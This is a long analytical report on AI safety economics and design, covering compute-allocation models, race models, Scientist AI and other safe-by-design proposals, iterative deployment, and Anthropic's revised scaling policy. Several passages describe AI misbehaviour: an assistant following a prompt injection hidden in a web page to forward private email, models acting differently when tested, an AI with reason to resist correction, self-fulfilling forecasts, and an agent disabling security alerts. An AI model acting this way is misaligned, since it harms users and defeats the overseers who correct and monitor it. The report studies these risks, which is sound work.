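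Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the cost that Jones leaves out. His model covers one developer over the 18 months between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer keeps the earlier split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

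The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Part of the hazard, which Gan calls state risk, comes from running an AI system of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the system is in use. The rest, which Gan calls step risk, comes from training a stronger system and depends on how much capability rises, however long that takes.

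Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard in every later month. The baseline assumes that knowledge never decays or becomes less useful for stronger models. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards, so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39.

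Safety research is worth more when it is done early, because its findings reduce the hazard from then on. Suppose researchers discover a method that halves all later hazard. If they find it at the start, the total hazard H falls from 1.39 to 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 50%. If they find it after half of the original hazard has passed, H falls only to 1.04 and the chance only to 65%. Early safety research also takes less from customers, because the developer has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

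Gan limits what customers may lose to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. If the developer stays within this limit by raising safety's share of compute once and holding it there, safety gets 14.8%, customers get 35.2%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the middle of the climb in capability, the chance falls to 51%. Customers lose the same amount, and capability is not delayed. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the second schedule lowers it to 14%.

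These figures are the results of a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, not an estimate of the actual danger. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall to 51% follows largely from that assumption.

Gan also chose the 11.5% cap. He doesn't convert lost services and lower risk into a common unit, so his model can be used to find the best use of a given sacrifice, but not how large the sacrifice should be. Returns do diminish in the model. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, tripling the cap to 34.5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 36%, and doubling that to 69.1% lowers it only to 30%.

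### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Safety research can instead take compute from capability research, and each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by 0.11 months in the baseline. The delay adds state risk but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow, and the second effect is larger. Moving a unit of compute to safety research therefore cuts the total hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

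But delay also makes customers wait for the compute that will become available when capability research ends. Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less value than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after that point. Below that share, taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

If customers could use all of the freed compute, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, well above that threshold. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers, or nobody wanted the extra service, the customer share would stay at 45%. In that case, taking compute from capability research would reduce the hazard by about a third more per unit of lost service than taking it from customers would.

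Other conditions can reverse this. When a developer already spends more than 64% of its compute on capability research, a small cut hardly slows that research, so taking compute from it does less harm than taking compute from customers, however much customers could use later. The same is true when the cap on lost services exceeds about 30%, because customers then have so little compute left that losing more hurts them badly. It is also true if the value of extra service to customers falls much faster than Gan assumes.

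At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic should free up extra compute for safety by slowing capability research. That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, because capability research alone may have taken less than 64% of that spending.

### Rivals and the speed of progress

Gan's developer has no competitors that respond to what it does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms leads to more speed and less safety, as in the race models described earlier. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner in the model, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms.

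When few firms are racing to build AGI, winning has a positive expected value despite the danger, and extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them too. Extra resources then raise the risk. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

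Slower progress isn't always safer either. If dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops advancing remains exposed to it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster is about 1% over 10 years but nearly 5% over 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. They find that the rate of progress that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

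This is a weaker argument for racing than it may appear. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, so protective technology speeds up too. A developer that moves compute from safety to capability speeds up only the dangerous side. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Gan's step risk depends on how far capability advances, so moving faster doesn't reduce it. Moving faster also means that less safety knowledge will have built up by the time each step comes.

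### How much safety the research buys

All these calculations depend on how much safer more safety research would make the world. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this the central unknown and says that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. The best recent evidence concerns the narrower question of whether AI agents can turn compute into solutions for known faults.

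In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models with publicly available weights. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. So when a failure can be scored reliably, a developer can probably reduce it by spending more on compute, because agents can try many methods and keep those that improve the score.

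These results fall well short of measuring productivity in Gan's sense. The models were small, and a method that makes a small model less sycophantic may not work on a frontier model. The failures were also ones people already knew how to measure. A model that hides its intentions during tests might score well on all ten measures and still be dangerous. Halving a measured failure could halve the hazard or barely change it.

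AI models have done poorly at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. That 60% is only modest evidence of any skill, because random guessing would average 50%, and with 92 pairs, luck alone often moves a score by five points or more.

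In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and a third below it. Being better at carrying out research evidently doesn't make a model better at choosing what to research. The test is limited because experts' preferences aren't the same as results, and because the estimate for humans implies that people would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

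These findings suggest that compute is productive when someone has already specified the problem and a way to score solutions. Human judgment still limits the rest of the work. If developers gave safety research far more chips next month, agents could work through the well-defined problems quickly, but the number of good new questions would grow more slowly.

In Gan's model, the best source of compute for safety depends on how much of safety learning needs dedicated compute. In the baseline, half needs none, because researchers learn, for example, from watching models in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, extra chips would add very little, and taking compute from capability research would be the better choice no matter how much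 compute customers could use later. The poor TASTE results are therefore some reason to give safety researchers more time as well as more chips.

### The best budget if productivity is high or low

Jones's starting point, with costs counted over all ten years, can show how the best budget changes with how productive safety research is. Suppose Americans face a 1% risk of extinction and spending can remove up to half of it. At $10 million a life, removing that half is worth $17 trillion to 340 million people. Suppose also that each halving of the remaining removable risk costs the same. Society should keep spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of lives. The table gives the results, without discounting future benefits.

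| Cost of each halving | Best total over ten years | Best spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 trillion | nothing | nothing | 0% |
| $10 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $240 billion | 0.8% |
| $3 trillion | $5.9 trillion | $590 billion | 2.0% |
| $1 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $360 billion | 1.2% |
| $100 billion | $690 billion | $69 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 0.04% |
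| $1 billion | $14 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.005% |

The best safety budget is largest when safety research is moderately productive. If the research achieves very little, it isn't worth paying for. If it is extremely productive, a small budget removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. So people who think safety research works very well don't have to support the largest budgets.

EA Crux Project estimates that the world now spends about $1 billion a year on AI safety. That is close to the best level if each halving of the risk costs about $1 billion. If each halving costs more, present spending is too low, up to a cost of nearly $12 trillion, where safety spending stops being worthwhile. Even if the true total were $5 billion a year, it would be too low for any cost per halving between about $5 billion and $12 trillion. So if the risk is about 1%, safety is underfunded across a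 very wide range of assumptions about how far each dollar reduces it.

Substantial safety spending would still be worthwhile if the risk were smaller. At a risk of 0.1%, the best budget falls from $69 billion to $36 billion a year, assuming that halving the risk still costs $100 billion. But the most worth paying to halve the risk falls tenfold, to about $1.2 trillion.

These are national totals, so they don't translate directly into a safety share for a developer, but they can be compared with the cost of meeting the demand for one third. At Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026, a third of its research compute would have cost roughly $4 billion a year. Several developers could meet the demand and together still spend less than the best budget in most rows of the table.

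Productivity also determines how long safety research takes. In his paper on ceilings and deadlines, Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the hazard below a ceiling of about 1% a month and to delay no level of capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all of the developer's compute. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

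If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay than promised under any policy, whatever the safety budget. At the assumed productivity, the developer can spend 7.5 months on safety first and then follow the original development path, and customers lose 4.1% of five years of services. The developer can catch up using only part of its compute because its stock of chips has grown by then.

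### The best budget if productivity is unknown

Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research is a poor reason to delay spending on it, because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses. Suppose each halving costs either $100 billion or $29 trillion, and nobody knows which. Spending $690 billion over ten years would bring a net gain of about $16 trillion if the cost is $100 billion, and a net loss of about $0.4 trillion if it is $29 trillion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the lower cost is more than about 1 in 40.

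Funders also do not have to commit the whole amount at once. They could spend for a year or two, check whether the methods work on larger models and on faults the researchers had not trained against, and then decide whether to continue. This would protect them against wasting most of the money, but it would lose some of the advantage of early research. If capability is advancing fast, the results may also arrive too late to guide the decision.

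A developer can also divide its compute sensibly before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan tested fixed divisions of compute under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the best fixed division under the 11.5% cap brought risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest level that a fully informed regulator could achieve with the divisions he tested. Where safety research does advance capability, the gap could reach 5.9 points. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding out which safety projects also speed up capability research than from measuring precisely how productive safety research is.

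## The case for designing safety in from the start

Economic models of safety spending assume that a developer can make whatever system it is building safer by devoting compute to safety. Advocates of safety by design think the choice of what to build matters more. They think that early decisions largely determine how dangerous a system can become, and that later spending can't fully make up for bad decisions.

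### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineering version of this argument owes most to Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in systems that rely on software. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in a passage that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes.

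One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Unfolding the lander's legs during the descent could briefly trigger the sensors that detected touchdown. The software was programmed to stop the engines once those sensors were triggered, so it probably stopped them while the lander was still in the air. The legs, sensors and software all did what their specifications required, and making any of them more reliable wouldn't have saved the spacecraft.

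Leveson proposes starting from the losses that people want to prevent. Engineers list the hazards, which INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, defines as system states that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Before they choose the parts, they turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the engines must not stop above the surface". Then they decide which part will enforce it. For the lander, this could have produced a rule that the software ignore the touchdown sensors until the radar showed the ground was close. *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* describes how engineers refine the constraints as the design takes shape.

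According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), engineers make 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety while they are developing the concept, requirements and overall architecture. That is a good reason to involve safety staff early, but it doesn't show that early decisions cause 70 to 90% of accidents, or that engineers know enough at that stage to make those decisions well. Designing for safety early also doesn't replace later safety work, which NASA continues through testing, operation and disposal.

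A hypothetical company builds an AI assistant that can read a user's private email, browse the web and send messages. Each tool passes its tests, and the model follows instructions well. Then the assistant opens a web page containing hidden instructions to forward the user's email to a stranger, and it follows them. If the company had started with the rule that no program exposed to outside text may send private data without approval, it would probably have given browsing and email to separate programs. Now that the product has launched, the company has to rebuild it or add a filter that attackers can try to get past.

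*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI and counts people and institutions as parts of the system. The assistant's safety would then also depend on whether users read the approval requests and whether managers let engineers delay a launch.

Some safety specialists think Leveson asks too much of designers. She believes accidents invariably result from design errors, according to *safe by design* (2020), whereas many resilience engineers put more weight on how people adapt to surprises. Her method also works best when engineers can say which part will enforce each constraint. Developers can put limits around a language model, but they can't assign a constraint to a part inside it, because its billions of weights are set by training rather than written by engineers. Some researchers therefore want to build a different kind of AI.

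### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes making AI safe, in which developers build a powerful system first and then look for ways to restrain it, from making safe AI, in which they choose a design that gives the system no reason to cause harm. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell calls the first phrasing "a conceptual trap" and asks for "provably beneficial" systems with formal mathematical guarantees.

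Developers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and a capable system may pursue it in ways they never intended. Russell proposes instead a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it would treat what people say and do as evidence of them.

Suppose such a machine has a plan with a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. If the machine first shows the owner the plan and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a separate rule requiring it.

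Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes Russell as saying that such machines "will always defer to humans", but the example doesn't support "always". A machine that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by asking. Asking is also worth less if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner misjudges the plan with probability *p*, asking is worth 6 − 10*p*, which falls below 2 once *p* exceeds 40%. A machine that was confident and wrong about what people want, or that considered them poor judges, could have reason to resist correction. Developers would have to keep it uncertain about the right things as it learned more, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that in a very capable system.

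### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the scientists who asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety, wants to build AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing the design.

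A language model learns to continue human text, including lies, threats and pleas, so it may pick up the drives behind them. Scientist AI's developers would start by sorting the training text into facts and records of what people said. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact. A forecast of future warming would be recorded only as something a certain person said at a certain time, and the system would still have to work out whether it is true.

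Next, the developers train a neural network called the Predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Another component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses for the Predictor to evaluate. For example, if three newspapers report a flood, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that a flood happened. The Predictor should give this hypothesis a high probability because it explains all three reports.

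The target is a Bayesian posterior, which weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. In the 2025 proposal, every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight and has to fit the data 1,024 times better to end up with equal weight.

Predictions then average over all the plausible theories. Suppose there are only two theories, both equally good, and a new chemical is harmless under the first but has a 20% chance of being toxic under the second. The right estimate of the chance that it's toxic is 10%. A model trained in the ordinary way can settle on the first theory and estimate 0%, which could be disastrous if the second is right.

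The finished Predictor takes in a statement and returns a number. In LawZero's example, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. The Predictor doesn't hold a conversation, use tools or remember earlier questions.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI should be very intelligent, but it can act only by giving probabilities, and its training is meant to keep goals from forming. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. A Predictor rewarded for forecasts that came true after people had seen them could similarly learn to make forecasts that influence people's actions and so come true.

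To prevent this, LawZero requires "consequence-invariance", meaning that nothing in training may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The developers train it on a fixed dataset, and they may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts did better in use. The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers when someone asks, because that is another question about the world.

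This ability also makes it useful as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, ordinary software queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees the answer and if the user doesn't. Releasing it would carry a 30% chance of harm, so the software withholds it. To guard an AI agent, the software would query the Predictor about each proposed action, such as installing a program update, and block the ones that are too risky.

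Someone has to set the threshold, which is hard because the rule in the 2026 version of the design compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, as does one that raises it from 1 in a million to 9 in a million. Designers would probably need a separate limit on the total risk.

### What the safety proof depends on

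In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, group possible Predictors by how far they are from the correct probabilities. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would make a specified harm too likely even with the guardrail in place. Their main result is

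chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

Their case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot works only if the Predictor wrongly rates 30 requests as safe, and half the Predictors in a group would make each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about one Predictor in a billion makes all 30. Even if training made such Predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a million.

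The argument is weakest where it assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all 30 requests come from the same laboratory, for example, a single false assumption about it could produce all 30 mistakes, and R might be closer to a half than to a billionth. Bengio and his co-authors argue that C is small because training gives no reward for causing harm. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes it, and no one can check R or C without training a Predictor.

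The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, people who misuse correct answers, attackers who craft misleading questions, or several Predictors that interact. The 2026 paper lists what the software for sorting facts from claims must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. If that software labeled a lie as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as true.

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. The 2025 paper describes a program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carries out the answers. LawZero would put any such agency in separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check its actions. But the proof covers only the Predictor, and the safety of agents built on top of it is still an open question. Leveson would expect this gap, because a system with a safe part isn't necessarily safe as a whole.

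### Proofs and built-in limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper co-written by Bengio and Russell, describes a broader family of designs. Each needs a world model that predicts what the AI's actions will do, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier might prove that the AI never breaks the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

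Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing alone can't assure that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT thoroughly for months, yet users got around its protections within a day of its release. Ordinary test results can also mislead. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, that suggests it fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average would still pass that test 37% of the time, and the result is weak evidence of how the car would perform on roads or among drivers unlike those in the test.

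They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their call for theory, although engineers learned some of that theory by studying collapsed bridges.

Suppose a delivery drone's specification requires it to stay at least five meters from people. The world model covers wind, motors and how people move, and the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is below one in a million per flight. The proof would still be correct if the drone crashed in an empty field and its battery started a fire, because the specification covers only distance from people. The Mars lander's software also met its requirements. A proof moves the risk from the AI to the specification and the world model, which is an improvement only if people can examine those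 more easily than they can examine the AI.

Developers can probably write a mathematical safety specification for a drone. For an AI that gives advice to millions of people, they would have to define harm mathematically and model every relevant effect of the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalize, and they suggest using several specifications at once. This would catch some omissions, but not a hazard that nobody had thought of.

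Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes an AI that can pursue its goals only within built-in limits. He set out the basic design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The AI uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results against its objectives, and takes the actions that score best. Some objectives are guardrails that its designers fix and training can't change. A language model, by contrast, produces its answer piece by piece, and its safety training makes bad answers less likely without ruling them out.

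How well a guardrail works depends heavily on whether it is a strict limit or only one more term in the score. Suppose a robot can take a 10-second route with a 1% chance of hitting someone or a 14-second route with almost no chance. If its designers count a collision as equal to 100 lost seconds, the short route scores 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11 seconds and the long one about 14, so the robot takes the short route. If they forbid any plan with a collision risk above 0.1%, it has to take the long one. Even a strict limit applies only to what the world model predicts. If the model doesn't recognize a child in a costume as a person, the robot can stay within its limit and still hit the child.

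A finished Scientist AI would have less reason than LeCun's AI to look for gaps in its limits, because it would have no goal that the limits obstruct. LeCun's design would be more directly useful for work such as robotics, where a machine has to act.

### Where these designs stand in 2026

Scientist AI has the most public money behind it. LawZero started in June 2025 with about C$40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The combined pledge is large for a research nonprofit, but Anthropic spent about as much on computing and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

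LawZero doesn't yet have a working Scientist AI to show. Its publicly listed research is mainly papers about the design. The one experiment listed tested whether existing language models could detect artificial disturbances in their own internal activity, which provides little evidence about whether the new design works. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

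LawZero, the best-known project for safety by design, will probably begin by selling a retrofit rather than its full design. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals because he now thinks things could go wrong sooner.

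That is a sensible use of an unfinished idea, but it gives up some of the idea's advantages. The 2025 paper says the short-term guardrail can be built by further training an existing frontier model, but the stronger safety claims depend on training from scratch. A guardrail that starts from the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's blind spots. Dalrymple and colleagues' arithmetic for backup systems shows why this matters. Two checks that each miss one danger in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million if their failures are independent, but still one in 1,000 if they fail on the same cases. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. These safeguards would help most where their weaknesses differ from the guardrail's.

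The other designs are also some way from replacing today's models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a research program, and proofs about narrow systems are much closer than proofs about a general assistant. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops AI based on world models. Its commercial success would show that such models are useful, but the guardrails would still need their own tests.

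Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has far more money than LawZero and has revealed much less. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, where he had helped lead the Superalignment team. At its founding, the company said it would develop safety and capability together and advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It has raised $7 billion and employs more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. As of late July 2026, it had given no public demonstration in two years, yet investors valued it at about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

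On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced an investment in SSI that should increase its computing capacity about tenfold. (LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia the same day.) Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after seeing some of its secret research. This suggests the research is promising, but Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use, and it may have been judging capability more than safety.

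In late August, Globes reported that one of SSI's investors expected its first model within days, and that some experts believed the model could update its own weights while reading a document. They expected these updates to make the model safer as well. The updates could also make it harder to test, because the model people use after a month would no longer be the one SSI tested. SSI has promised to develop safety and capabilities together, but it has published so little that outsiders can't tell whether it has solved this problem or how it would know that safety was ahead.

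### If rivals don't wait

A safe design that arrives late may not protect anyone. Bengio and his co-authors say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find ways around it. If LawZero's best model is a year behind the frontier, it can guard last year's agents but may not be able to guard the newer ones companies are already using. The lag may be longer than a year, because the methods for finding explanatory theories had worked only on narrow subjects and small networks when the 2025 paper appeared.

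In the CBS News interview, Bengio says companies should stop developing more capable systems until they know how to control them. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead require developers of AI above some level of risk or capability to prove that it is safe. A company that rushed to build a model without such proof could not legally release it in countries with this law. This requirement would do more for new designs than a bigger research budget, but only if regulators could resist pressure to accept weak proofs.

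Without a law or an agreement, the new designs have to compete on their merits. LawZero expects more compute to make the Predictor both more accurate and safer, so a developer wouldn't have to choose between them. A bank or hospital might well pay for an AI that gives reliable probabilities. But many customers want agents that complete tasks, and a system that only makes predictions can't do that without extra software that the safety proof doesn't cover.

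Developers could also adopt parts of the design without waiting for the rest. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that she could see companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, building LawZero's methods into their own models. Labeling claims by source, for instance, might make a language model more honest. But if a company then rewarded the model for answers users liked, this would break the rule against training on consequences, and LawZero's proof would no longer apply.

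## The case for adding safeguards as systems are built and used

No specification can cover a hazard nobody has thought of. Developers who favor releasing AI in steps think many important hazards are of this kind, so they expect to learn more from a limited system in use than from a long attempt to plan a perfect one. They still want safeguards before release, but they expect the first ones to have gaps and want to find those gaps while systems are weak enough that mistakes do little harm.

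### What tests miss

Suppose a coding agent does serious damage in one of every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks before release has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, it will do serious damage about ten times. The developer learns of a fault that its own testing would probably have missed, but only after customers have been harmed.

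More tests would help with that fault, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test a model in every situation it might meet. Models can also recognize a test and change their behavior. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, though most people would expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. The scores still had some value, because models that did better in the tests tended to do better in use too.

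In real use, AI systems also make mistakes that few people would think to test for. One OpenAI user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. OpenAI can easily test for this mistake now that it knows about it. Neilon (2024) points out in *From Crisis to Control* that people have also got new capabilities out of released models by connecting them to other software or by wording requests in unexpected ways. Tests before release may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

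### OpenAI's argument for small steps

OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to an AGI that could change the world. A company that expects such a jump can prepare only by practicing extreme caution on weak systems, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's explanation of why it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

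Iterative deployment is based on the view that developers can add safeguards as systems are built and used. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers and users can find its faults while they are still minor, and most of the fixes should carry over to the next system.

thezvi thinks a company that works this way will inevitably respond too late. He also warns OpenAI against deciding that it looked silly over GPT-2 without understanding exactly why holding the model back was a mistake. This is a fair warning, since a sensible precaution against an uncertain danger will often look unnecessary afterwards. The argument for small steps also fails if the steps are large, and OpenAI itself now says that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

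Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to safety rules. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study only the accidents that could damage the reactor core. Drug regulators require trials that measure effects chosen in advance. Karnofsky explains that nobody could do the same in 2024 for the risk that AI would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers would have had to know which weapons and attackers to worry about and how much help a model could give, and they had no dangerous model to study.

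Firm answers might come only after such models exist. Karnofsky therefore thinks it is unrealistic to halt AI until risk management matures, and unwise to leave AI unregulated until then. He would judge a company less by how rigorous its first safety rules are than by how often it revises them and whether it resolves the questions they left open. But a company under commercial pressure can also weaken its rules when it revises them, as critics accused Anthropic of doing in 2026.

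### Anthropic's capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first plan to tie safeguards to what a model can do. If a model passed a specified level of capability, such as enough biological skill to help create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it expected to know more once models were closer to needing them.

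Anthropic (2026) reports that it built much better classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It did this to meet the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

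It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

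Anthropic also concluded that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models, at the higher levels, might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, says its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" to meet.

On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main changes were these.

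| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic would pause development and release, with an exception if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels ahead, the later ones largely undefined | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
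| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

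Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, accepts that the competition argument may have some truth but calls it a poor excuse for abandoning a central promise, since political conditions can change. The loss of the pause commitment alarmed Williams and Freund at first, and they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have cost it relatively little.

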